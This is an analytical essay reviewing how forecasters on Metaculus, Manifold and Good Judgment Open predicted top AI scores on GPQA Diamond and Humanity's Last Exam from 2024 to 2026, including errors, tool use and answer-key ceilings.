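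The closing forecast was also nearly exact on a companion question about GAIA, a test in which AI assistants carry out tasks that need web browsing and other tools. In romeodean (2024), *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?*, 19 forecasters gave a closing forecast of 65%, and the result was 65.12%. Forecasters are very unlikely to come within a fifth of a point on two AI benchmarks far in advance, so these closing forecasts, like the 95% at the end of Barnett's question on MATH, mostly reflect news that forecasters had already read.

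Forecasts from spring and summer 2024 are the ones that would show foresight. Metaculus set the date for its "spot" score, which grades the predictions standing at a single time, as 27 March, three days after the question opened. No published review of the question seems to report what the crowd expected then or in the months before o1.

The Manifold price is a rough substitute. If traders gave a 50% chance of passing 74% on Diamond by the end of the year, their median forecast for the year's best score was about 74%, and the score error was about −14 points. If the bar they had in mind was 81.3%, the error was about −6 points. Either way, they underestimated the best score, but they were much closer than the forecasters who had missed MATH by 38 points. I would not rely heavily on this estimate, because it is based on one trader's memory of one price in a play-money market.

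In March, two simple rules would have produced such different forecasts that a sensible forecaster could have put the median almost anywhere between them. A forecast of no change would have been 28 points too low. A straight line from GPT-4's 39% in November to Claude 3 Opus's 59.5% in March would have passed 100% by the autumn, partly because only Claude's score used voting.

By July, two scores could be compared more fairly because both came from a vote over 32 answers: Claude 3 Opus had 59.5% in early March, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 67.2% in late June. Extending that line gives 74% in late September and about 81% at the end of the year. Models passed 74% in mid-September and ended the year at 87.7%. A trend drawn from two points is unreliable, and the same exercise in March gave a badly wrong forecast. Still, someone who extended this line in July would have done better than the market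 without knowing what OpenAI was building.

### How o1 gained 27 points

Before o1, many people thought progress had stalled. Andrew White, a chemist at the research non-profit FutureHouse, said observers were surprised and disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4, in remarks quoted by Human Progress. White thought o1 had changed that. Given one attempt per question, o1 scored 27 points higher on Diamond than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

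The difference came mainly from OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. OpenAI reports that o1 learned this way to notice its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* also attributes the improvement mainly to this training, which it says made the model's reasoning more focused and precise.

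Noticing mistakes helps a lot on hard questions that take many steps. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It reaches the right answer in about 35% of attempts. If it learns to correct half of its errors, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole calculation about 60% of the time. On a one-step question, the same improvement would only raise the score from 90% to 95%.

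The results by subject fit this explanation. The figures below are for single attempts, and the last column weights each subject's gain by its share of the 198 questions.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 14.5 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 11.5 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.7 |

Physics questions often need a chain of calculations, while biology questions depend more on knowing the relevant facts. The biology result is weak evidence by itself, since each biology question is worth more than five points. The table also shows that the "expert" score was uneven across subjects, with o1 close to perfect in physics but missing more than a third of the chemistry questions. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

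A sudden rise in scores can also be an artefact of how people choose the questions. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, argues in an interview published by The Transcript Desk that a test built from tasks current models fail is likely to see a surge later, because its designers have picked out odd weaknesses that developers can then fix with new training data. GPQA is less exposed to this problem because its makers filtered the questions by testing them on people. Developers could still have trained for it, but o1 improved just as dramatically on AIME, a demanding high school mathematics exam with quite different material. It solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o had solved 12%.

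The size of the jump also depends on which model o1 is compared with. It scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was not the best earlier model on this test. GPT-4o's majority-vote score was 56.1%, lower than Claude 3 Opus's in March. The best majority-vote score rose from 59.5% in March to 67.2% in June, and o1-preview raised it to 78.3% in September. That last rise, 11 points in under three months, was fast but not dramatically faster than the one before it. Reasoning models may have kept up the earlier pace as ordinary models became harder to improve, though it is hard to know what the scores would have been without them.

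OpenAI's researchers were better placed to forecast these gains than anyone outside the company. Their charts of o1's AIME results show accuracy rising smoothly with the amount of computing used in training and with the amount used while answering. A company with such charts can make a reasonable guess about how its next model will perform. Outsiders saw no sign of the gains until September 2024, when GPQA scores jumped. Scores rose another ten points when OpenAI announced o3 fourteen weeks later.

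### Had anyone expected it?

The most prominent forecast came in June 2024 from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner (2024) called tests like GPQA the hardest still unsolved, compared Claude 3 Opus's score of about 60% with about 80% for PhDs in the field, and wrote: "I expect this benchmark to fall as well, in the next generation or two." Here, "as well" refers to MMLU and MATH. Aschenbrenner had just reviewed the 2021 forecasts for MATH and concluded that one should never bet against deep learning.

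Aschenbrenner's forecast held up. If "fall" means passing the 80% he cites for experts, o3 did it six months later, and one could fairly call o1 and o3 the next two generations. If it means saturation, that came more than a year later, after OpenAI had also released GPT-5. But the forecast gave no date, score or definition of a generation, so it would have been difficult to get wrong. It deserves credit mainly for predicting continued progress when many people were saying that progress had stalled.

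Aschenbrenner's account of where progress would come from is more impressive. In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes. If they could use millions, they might gain as much as from a thousandfold increase in training compute. He bases this estimate on research on the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computing during play could replace 10 times more in training. He suggests that models might learn to use more tokens through reinforcement learning (RL): "Perhaps a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct". OpenAI announced something close to this three months later.

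Aschenbrenner was probably drawing in part on rumours about a reasoning project at OpenAI, which had circulated since November 2023. He lists San Francisco gossip among the essay's sources, along with public information. The chapter treats longer reasoning as one ingredient of AI systems that could do a remote worker's job by 2027. It gives no estimate of how many points the method would add on GPQA, or when.

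The same chapter reports that OpenAI had raised GPT-4's score from about 40% to about 50% since its release, through better training on top of the same underlying model. This improvement was public by June 2024 and was a good reason to doubt that the next large gain would require a bigger model.

Others did tie the gain to a bigger model. Matthew Barnett created two Manifold markets, *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* and *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy*. A model would count if OpenAI called it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if over 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers considered it GPT-4's successor. When o1 passed both thresholds, one trader said the 70% question was over. Another replied that o1 was not a major release under the rules. The markets stayed open because OpenAI had not called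 the model GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

Few people traded in either market, and the prices were inconsistent. In April 2025 the market for the 70% threshold implied a 66% chance, while Manifold's market for the 74% threshold implied 85%, even though any model that beats 74% also beats 70%. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, with a reported score of 71.4%. Under a literal reading of the rules, that score should probably have resolved the 70% market as yes and the 74% market as no. Barnett's 74% market instead resolved as yes on 28 August 2025, after GPT-5 came out and almost a year after an OpenAI model first passed 74%.

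Some people expected models to match experts on GPQA soon, and at least one described roughly the right method. Nobody seems to have published a forecast before September 2024 that combined the method, a score and a date. Even after o1, o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, surprised people who track benchmarks professionally. o3 scored 25.2%, while earlier models had managed 2%. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called the result "far better than our team expected so soon after release" (quoted on 24 December in Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

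The same article, published four days after the o3 announcement, describes GPQA as one of the few recent benchmarks that models had not yet saturated. This was still true, because o3 scored ten points higher than o1, enough to distinguish them easily, and was still several points below any plausible ceiling.

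## 2025: forecasts that HLE would pass 50% within the year

Phan and colleagues released HLE in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3. When they released it, the best model they had tested on the full set was o1, which scored 8.0%, but they thought it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025".

"Plausible" isn't a probability, so no outcome could have shown it to be wrong. Hendrycks was even more cautious in Scale AI's release statement, saying "We can't predict how quickly the models will advance." eWeek's *Can AI Pass Humanity's Ultimate Intelligence Test?* reported something closer to an ordinary forecast, that Hendrycks suspected scores could pass 50% by the end of the year. These statements are compatible, since someone can think an outcome is quite possible without predicting it.

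McKenna (2025) reports in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* that Hendrycks said that once models score over 50%, it is safe to say humans have met their match on such questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026), human experts score around 90%, but only in their own fields. Nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so one person taking the whole exam would presumably score far below 50%.

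*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version that *Nature* published on 28 January 2026, omits the sentence about 50%, which is still in the preprint. It keeps only the more general remark that benchmarks "are quickly saturated", with models going from near zero to near perfect in a short time. *Nature* accepted the paper on 25 November 2025 and published it four weeks after the forecast expired, so there was little reason to keep the sentence.

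### Scores during the year

Models improved rapidly on HLE in 2025, but how rapidly depends on whether they could use tools. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety test models without tools. Developers often report higher scores with tools, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects these. All scores below are for the full set, including questions with images.

| Month in 2025 | System | Without tools | With tools |
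|---|---|---|---|
| January | o1 | 8.0% | |
| February | OpenAI's deep research | | 26.6% |
| April | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% | |
| July | Grok 4 | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| July | Grok 4 Heavy | | 44.4% |
| August | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 35.2% |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 45.8% |
| December | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 50.0% |
| December | Zoom's own system | | 53.0% |

Deep research, an o3-based agent that searches the web for five to thirty minutes, caused the first big change in expectations. McKenna called its score a nearly threefold jump over the roughly 9% of o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Part of that jump came from letting the system look things up, since the other two models had answered without tools. In April, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) still listed only one model above 10%, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

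Tools added about 14 points to Grok 4's score, 10 to GPT-5's and 7 or 8 to Gemini 3 Pro's. These figures are rough because the developers ran one test and the makers of HLE ran the other.

The year-end score without tools also varies slightly by source. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) quotes the Center for AI Safety's figure of 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was still the highest on 2 February 2026. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives the same number, while Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE* (2026), a collection of published results, lists 37.2%. The one-point difference doesn't change the verdict on any forecast below.

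### Metaculus

On 18 March, six weeks after deep research came out, Metaculus opened *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025), which asked for the best score any AI would reach on the full exam before 2026. The first 14 forecasters had a median of 64.6%. The middle half of their combined distribution ran from 50.6% to 75.1%, so they gave models about a three-in-four chance of passing 50% and were considerably more confident than the makers of HLE had been.

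The median then fell as more people took part:

| Forecasters so far | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64.6% | 50.6% to 75.1% |
| 24 | 55.4% | |
| 24 | 49.3% | 43.5% to 57.4% |
| 54 | 51.9% | 40.1% to 62.5% |
| 60 | 50.1% | 38.6% to 61.6% |

The number of forecasters on a question only grows, so it shows the chronological order of most of these medians. The exceptions are two medians at 24 forecasters, 55.4% on the Metaculus question itself and 49.3% in the list of similar questions beside elifland (2022), a question about reading comprehension. Whichever came first, the median dipped below 50% and later recovered slightly.

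The last two medians, 51.9% and 50.1%, date from the second half of the year. Metaculus displayed the first beside its old question on MATH and the second beside its *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset on the* (2022), after both questions had closed on 29 June. By then, the crowd thought models were about as likely to miss 50% as to pass it.

The early forecasters may have been extrapolating from deep research's score, which would explain the fall from 65%. In the following weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro more than doubled the record without tools, but its 18.8% was still lower than deep research's score. This explanation is a guess, and with only 14 people, a few bold forecasts could have moved the median a long way.

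### Manifold

Traders in two Manifold markets gave different probabilities that the best HLE score in 2025 would pass 50%. In May, traders in *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* gave a 93% chance to a score above 25%, 55% to one above 50% and 18% to one above 75%. *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam by* divided the scale into ranges ten points wide, and in the same month traders gave the ranges above 50% a combined chance of 37%.

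If both markets were sure to settle on the same score, a trader could have guaranteed a profit by paying 37 for the ranges above 50% and 45 to bet against "above 50%" in the threshold market, a total of 82 for a payout of 100. However, prices move as people trade, and the profit would have been in play money. The rules also differed slightly. The threshold market accepted Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources", while the range market used other sources only if the leaderboard was out of date.

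Neither set of rules said whether the AI could use tools. When one trader in the range market asked about this, another replied that an AI with tools "still remains AI", as long as the tools didn't include people. A third saw live web access as a step towards chatting with human experts, because the model then relies more on human knowledge and less on its own. The market's creator had planned to judge such cases personally, but handed the decision to a consensus of reliable sources or moderators after starting to build up a decent position in the market.

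By August, the range market had moved in the wrong direction. Manifold's traders gave a 57% chance to a score of 50% or more, up from 37% in May, and a 13% chance to a score between 30% and 40%, down from 22%. The obvious cause is July's results with tools, when Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent scored 41.6%. GPT-5, released on 7 August, is a less likely cause because it scored lower than either with tools, and its 25.3% on Scale AI's leaderboard was less than four points above the next model.

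The August prices also show that traders were unsure whether results with tools would count. If they did, the best score was already above 40%, and the ranges below 40% were worthless. Those ranges still had a combined price of about 21%, so traders must have thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that tool scores wouldn't count.

Manifold's threshold market had fallen from 55% to 11% by early December. GPT-5 Pro had scored 31.6% on the makers' leaderboard, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam, and Gemini 3 Pro had since raised the record without tools to about 38%. That was a large improvement, but a model would have needed about 12 more points by the end of the month to reach 50%.

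### Bolder forecasts

A few forecasts were much higher. In April, about a dozen traders in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score on the* put the chance of a score of at least 85% before 2026 at 18%. Some days later it was 26%. This looks too high even compared with the other markets, since traders in the larger threshold market gave a score above 75% only an 18% chance in May. Traders in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score on the* put the chance of reaching 95% before 2026 at only 3% mid-year.

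Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, wrote in February that HLE "could be saturated within the next 12 months". McKenna reports that this depended on models improving about as fast as they had on earlier academic tests. A year later, the best score without tools was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think according to Live Science, and the best score with tools was 55.0%. Both were far from saturation, but Downing had only said "could", so this forecast can't be scored either.

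One user of X, @chatgpt21, made a clearer prediction: "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year." *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such statements, judged this false, citing Gemini 3 Pro's score of 37.2%. The prediction was also 22 points too high for models using tools.

### Did models pass 50%?

Without tools, no model passed 50% on the full set in 2025. The best score that year was about 38%, and the record was still below 50% in mid-February 2026.

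With tools, AI systems passed 50% on 29 December, when Zoom, the video-call company, reported 53.0% for its own system. OpenAI had reported 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. On 2,500 questions, a score that rounds to 50.0% means 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 right answers, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have scored exactly 50%, or slightly above or below. Manifold's range market counted boundary results in the higher range, so it would have placed 50.0% in the range from 50% to 60%, but Manifold's threshold market required a score above 50%.

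Models with tools passed 50% on the questions without images on 9 July, less than six months after HLE came out. Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on these 2,158 questions but 44.4% on the full set. If both figures come from the same run, it correctly answered about 1,094 of the text questions and about 16 of the 342 with images, or roughly 5%. Zoom's system scored 55.2% on the text questions in December, and the same calculation gives it about 39% on those with images. Forecasters of the full-set score therefore had to predict progress in reading images as well as in reasoning.

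All the tool scores may be inflated, because search engines have indexed copies of HLE and articles discussing its questions, and a system that searches the web could find an answer instead of working it out. Zoom marks the systems whose developers mention filtering out such pages. Grok 4 Heavy is not marked, though its developer may have used a filter without mentioning it. Among the marked systems, a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the first to pass 50% on the text questions, with 51.0% on 6 November.

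Manifold's range market listed Scale AI's leaderboard as its main source. By the makers' scores, the winning range was 30% to 40%, and "above 50%" was false in the threshold market. A trader who had bet on "above 50%" could have cited Zoom's result and the words "other credible sources", but the price of 11% in early December suggests that most traders expected the market to be resolved from the leaderboard. Metaculus asked about the full exam, which rules out text-only scores but leaves unclear whether scores achieved with tools count.

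### Errors without and with tools

The errors below are measured against published model scores, regardless of how the platform resolved the question. The medians for the Manifold markets are estimates that assume the probability in each range is spread evenly across it.

| Forecast | Median or stated score | Error without tools | Error with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| @chatgpt21 | 75% | +37 | +22 |
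| Metaculus, 14 forecasters | 64.6% | +26 | +12 |
| Metaculus, 24 forecasters | 55.4% | +17 | +2 |
| Manifold thresholds, May | about 53% | +15 | 0 |
| Manifold ranges, August | about 53% | +15 | 0 |
| Metaculus, 54 forecasters | 51.9% | +14 | −1 |
| Metaculus, 60 forecasters | 50.1% | +12 | −3 |
| Metaculus, 24 forecasters | 49.3% | +11 | −4 |
| Manifold ranges, May | about 44% | +6 | −9 |

Every forecast in the table was too high for scores without tools, but most were within four points of the score with tools, which is very good given how much scores had risen. The range market's May forecast was the most accurate for scores without tools and one of the less accurate for scores with them.

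The scores of the yes/no forecasts depend even more on whether results with tools count. Manifold's 11% from early December gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if they don't, but 0.79 if they do, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. Models passed the threshold with tools only three days before the deadline. If Zoom had announced its result slightly later, GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0% would have been the final result.

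The later Metaculus forecasts look better when their ranges are considered. The result without tools was 38.3%, just below the lower end of the middle half at 60 forecasters, which was 38.6%. Forecasters should expect a result that low about one time in four. The interval score, which penalizes a miss outside this kind of range by four times its size, improved from 74 at 14 forecasters to 24 at 60, mostly because forecasters lowered the range. The range was also wider than at 24 forecasters, when the median of 49.3% was slightly closer to the result than later medians but the narrow range led to a score of 35.

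In January, a forecast of no change would have been 30 points too low for scores without tools, so the makers' 50%, if we treat it as a forecast, was much better. By August the record was 25.3%, and a forecast of no change would have been 13 points too low. Manifold's range market in August was about 15 points too high, so its traders would have done slightly better on the makers' leaderboard by forecasting no change.

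### Why were the forecasts too high?

Forecasters had underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and GPQA for years. Epoch AI found that most median forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were close, so forecasters probably overestimated HLE scores at least partly because of something about HLE itself.

Confusion over whether scores with tools counted is the best-supported explanation. Forecasters had seen deep research score 26.6%, and many may have been predicting the best score of any AI system, with or without tools. If so, the typical forecast of about 50% was nearly right. This explanation fits the threshold market less well, because its description listed only scores without tools, all below 9%, and its traders still expected about 53%.

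Careful attention to tool scores would not have been enough either. The record with tools rose from 26.6% in early February to 44.4% in early July. A straight line through these scores reaches 64% at the end of the year, 11 points too high. The same method was more accurate without tools, where the record rose from 18.8% in April to 25.3% in August. Extending that line gives 33%, five points too low. To reach 50%, models would have had to improve about three times as fast for the rest of the year, so people who watched the makers' leaderboard had good reason in August to doubt that models would pass 50% on it.

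Past experience probably also influenced the forecasts. Hendrycks mentioned MATH in the release statement, and Downing's forecast explicitly relied on earlier tests. The record on MATH had once jumped 43 points in about a year. The same gain on HLE, starting from o1's 8.0%, would have brought the top score to 51% by the end of 2025, almost exactly the 50% that many forecasters chose. There is no sign that anyone did this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence. But forecasters who had learned from MATH to expect sudden jumps would naturally have arrived at a similar figure.

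These bold forecasts could overshoot by more than the cautious 2021 forecasts for MATH. A forecast of 65% on HLE, made when the record was 27% even with tools, could be too high by almost 40 percentage points. The errors may have changed direction partly because forecasters no longer stayed close to the current score.

HLE may have been harder to improve on than forecasters expected because many of its questions depend on obscure facts. One early trader suspected that o3 might not do much better than GPT-4o if the exam was "knowledge heavy". That was too pessimistic, but the worry was sensible, because more reasoning doesn't help a model much if it has never learned the relevant fact, such as how many tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. The benefit of tools is consistent with this, since models can use them to look up facts, although running code also helps with calculations.

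In the *Nature* paper, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time models doubled the length of their reasoning, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The fall may be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the longer reasoning, because models tend to think longest about the questions they find hardest, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of reasoning length, researchers would have to give a model the same questions with different limits on its reasoning.

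Wrong answers in the official key would also lower scores. In July 2025, FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, according to Wikipedia. Those subjects make up about 18% of HLE, so the errors would affect about 5% of all questions. A model that would otherwise get 40% of those questions right would lose about two points, which is too little to explain an overshoot of 12 to 15 points. If 30% of the answers were wrong in every subject, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38% would mean that it solved about 55% of the questions with correct official answers, and the forecasts would look accurate. But FutureHouse's estimate doesn't cover mathematics, the largest part of the exam.

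Scale AI's changes to the question set may have slightly lowered scores with tools. On 3 April, after the first Metaculus forecasts, it announced that it had removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. It looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checked each one by hand. Deep research took the exam before this cleanup, so its 26.6% probably made later progress with tools look easier than it was. Scale AI found that scores without tools stayed about the same, so the cleanup can't explain why forecasts for its leaderboard were too high.

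Riemer and Peter argue that developers optimise their models for HLE, which would have raised scores. If they are right, the forecasts would have been even further off without that optimisation.

The makers' own guess may also have influenced the forecasters. All the Metaculus medians after the first were between 49% and 56%, close to the makers' figure of 50%, which everybody following HLE had read. This could be anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already seen, but 50% is also a natural answer for someone who is very uncertain. The individual predictions have a simpler explanation. *2025 in AI predictions* points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress, so a collection of their statements will contain many that are too high. The review found this pattern for 2025 generally, and @chatgpt21's forecast fits it well. Metaculus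 is less affected because it asked everyone for a number, including people who expected slow progress, though those who chose to answer may still have been unusually optimistic about AI.

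## 2025 and 2026: forecasts for scores close to the ceiling

By November 2025, the best models missed fewer than one in ten GPQA Diamond questions, and forecasters had to consider something that had hardly mattered before: flawed questions limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. A forecaster who ignores this limit can be right about how fast models are improving and still predict too high a score. The same problem arose on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2026, but at lower scores, because its answer key probably contains more mistakes.

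### 93% and then 98% on GPQA Diamond

The Metaculus question *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores* covers the top GPQA Diamond score at the end of each year. In November 2025, the combined forecasts of its 21 participants were 92.8% for 2025 and 98.1% for 2026.

The forecast for 2025 was accurate. AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% on 11 December. The leading models may have scored about a point higher with more computing time, but the error would still be small. The forecast was also easy, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November and CodeSOTA, another collection of results, lists it at 91.9%. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

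The forecast for 2026 was bolder than it looks. A rise from 92.8% to 98.1% is only 5.3 points, but it means that the share of wrong answers falls from 7.2% to 1.9%, a cut of almost three quarters in one year. Models have roughly halved their wrong answers instead:

| Time | Model | Score | Wrong answers out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 16 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 15 |
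| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 11 |
| By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 7 |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | | 98.1% | 4 |

The last actual score comes from the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. The forecast is about two points above that score, with a few weeks of the year left.

Those two points may be hard to gain. GPT-6 Astra got 96.3% at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 96.1% at "max", so extra reasoning no longer seemed to help. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, was only two questions behind with 95.3%. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed Diamond from its overall index of model intelligence because models had saturated it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which presented the company's new model in November, included a table of 14 benchmarks without GPQA. A model could therefore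 reach 98% without anyone publishing the score.

Small differences between testers also matter more near the ceiling. Epoch AI compared the Diamond scores that seven developers had reported for their models with its own runs. Six of the seven figures were higher than Epoch AI's, by up to 2.8 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The developers' figures are therefore accurate enough for judging the 2024 forecasts, which were off by 6 to 14 points. They could still be a point or two too high, though, and the current record is only two points from the forecast.

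### What a perfect model would score on Diamond

By one estimate, about 95% of Diamond questions are sound, which leaves about ten flawed ones. Both expert validators had to agree with the official answer, but flawed questions could still get through because the writer and both validators can share a misconception or all fill in an assumption that the question should have stated.

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is consistent with the estimate, even though it is higher than 95%, because Diamond is multiple choice and a model can match a wrong official answer by luck. Suppose a model answers all 188 sound questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of matching the official answer on each of the ten flawed ones. It would score 190.5 out of 198 on average, or 96.2%.

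The near-perfect match with GPT-6 Astra's score is partly a coincidence, because the number of flawed questions is only a rough estimate and a capable model doesn't answer them at random. It may well guess the intended assumption when a question leaves one out, but it will almost never pick the official answer when another option is plainly correct.

Even so, the calculation makes 98% look too high. A score of 98% takes 194 right answers, so even a model that got every other question right would have to match the answer key on six of the ten flawed ones. The chance of doing so by luck is about 2%, though the chance that at least one of many models does is higher. The Metaculus forecast is reasonable if Diamond has only about five flawed questions and the best model gets everything else right.

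Models could also exceed the ceiling by memorising the answers. The questions have been public since November 2023, and a model trained on the answer key could reproduce the key's mistakes, so a score of 100% would be better evidence of leaked answers than of scientific ability.

### Which 95%?

Six traders took part in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025). In March 2026 they gave 2026 a 67% chance, 2027 10%, 2028 15% and 2029 6%. Thin trading probably explains why 2028 had a higher chance than 2027.

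The traders favoured the right year for Diamond, since both Vals AI and Artificial Analysis had measured scores above 95% by the autumn. This was easy to predict by March, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's published score of 94.3% was already within about two questions of 95%.

But the market's rules require 95% on the standard set of 448 questions. The description gives 88.4% as the best score in July 2025, which is almost certainly a Diamond score, so the creator seems to have mixed up the two sets. Wu's market on beating the experts had the same problem a year earlier.

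The ceiling on the full set is probably lower, because it includes questions on which the experts disagreed. To reach 95%, a model can miss at most 22 of the 448 questions. If it misses seven on Diamond, as GPT-6 Astra did, it can miss only 15 of the other 250. If 10% of those 250 are flawed and the model matches the official answer on a quarter of the flawed ones, it will miss about 19 and score about 94% overall.

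Developers rarely report scores on the full set. If nobody publishes a qualifying result before 2030, the market resolves as "Not Applicable". Some of the remaining third of the probability may therefore reflect doubts about the rules rather than the models.

### When models passed 50% on HLE

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Models with tools barely reached that score in time, and models without tools didn't reach it until 2026.

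The record without tools was still 48.4% in mid-February 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, scored 59.0% without tools according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a review that repeats Anthropic's figures. The record must have passed 50% between those dates. The leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% in April and Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% in May, but its rankings don't show whether these models used tools.

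| What counts | First score to reach 50% | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions only, with tools | 9 July 2025 | +6 months |
| Full set, with tools, exactly 50.0% | 11 December 2025 | +3 weeks |
| Full set, with tools, clearly above 50% | 29 December 2025 | +2 days |
| Full set, without tools | mid-February to 9 June 2026 | −1½ to −5 months |

The last row is the fairest test, since Phan and colleagues measured their own first scores without tools. Treated as a forecast, their remark was 12 points too high at the end of 2025, and at most about five months too early. That is decent for a forecast made eleven months ahead, when the best model scored 8% on the test, and its timing was much closer than that of the 2021 forecast for MATH, which put a score of 50% three years too late.

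### The Good Judgment Open question

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened a question on 6 February 2026 about the highest HLE score that the Center for AI Safety's dashboard will show on 18 December. The record was then 38.3%. A day later, forecasters put the probability at 34% for a score from 50% to 55%, 45% for 55% to 65%, and 21% for 65% to 75%. They gave no chance to a score below 50% or to one of 75% or higher.

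The page also shows how much each probability had changed in the past 24 hours, and the changes imply that all seven ranges had started at an equal 14.29%. The forecast therefore came from the first people to answer, perhaps only one or two. They were also overconfident about the bottom ranges. A model had to gain almost 12 points in ten months to reach 50%, which was likely but not guaranteed.

The median forecast is about 59% if we spread the probability evenly within each range. That implies a gain of about 20 points by December, compared with 30 points during 2025, so the first forecasters expected progress to slow.

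The question is still open in early December 2026, but other test results suggest roughly how it will resolve. Fable 5's 59.0% in June would fall in the 55% to 65% range. Independent scores from Artificial Analysis in August were a little lower, at 55.5% for Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5, using only the 2,158 questions without images. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading on several tests, including HLE, and scores across them rose slightly. Such a change could move a model across the 55% boundary.

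Anthropic reports much higher scores for its newer models, but with tools:

| Model | HLE with tools |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% |

Fable 5.2's 74.2% probably won't count, because the Center for AI Safety tests models without tools. In 2025, tools added between 7 and 14 points. If that still holds, Fable 5.2 would score between 60% and 67% without them, which could be above or below the 65% boundary.

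Anthropic's safeguards make this estimate less certain. Fable 5.2 sends many biology questions, even harmless ones, to a weaker Opus model, and HLE contains plenty of biology. Anthropic says it measured its own scores with the safeguards on, so the 74.2% already includes their effect, but another tester's questions may trigger them more or less often.

The result also depends on which models the Center for AI Safety has tested by 18 December. The forecasting question describes HLE as a set of 2,500 questions and has no rule for a switch by the dashboard to HLE-Diamond, the newer 1,000-question version.

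A final score of about 60% would almost match the first forecasters' median for December. But if Anthropic's figure is comparable with the dashboard's, Fable 5 had already reached that median in June, so they had underestimated progress by about six months. A year earlier, the typical error on HLE was to overestimate progress.

### How many HLE answers are wrong?

Estimates of HLE's ceiling vary widely because people have checked different parts of it in different ways. FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, which would be only about 5% of the whole exam. If all the other answers were correct, a perfect model would score about 95%.

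*HLE-Verified*, a paper from February 2026, covers the whole set. In the first stage, specialists reviewed each question and its answer, with AI models as a cross-check. Only 641 of the 2,500 questions (about 26%) passed unchanged.

This doesn't mean the other 74% have wrong answers. A question can fail because its wording is unclear or because reviewers cannot confirm a correct answer. Model scores also rule out such a high error rate. Fable 5's 59.0% means 1,475 of its answers were marked correct, so even if it solved all 641 approved questions, it matched the official answer on more than 800 of those that failed. Most HLE questions require an exact answer, which a model will rarely match by luck.

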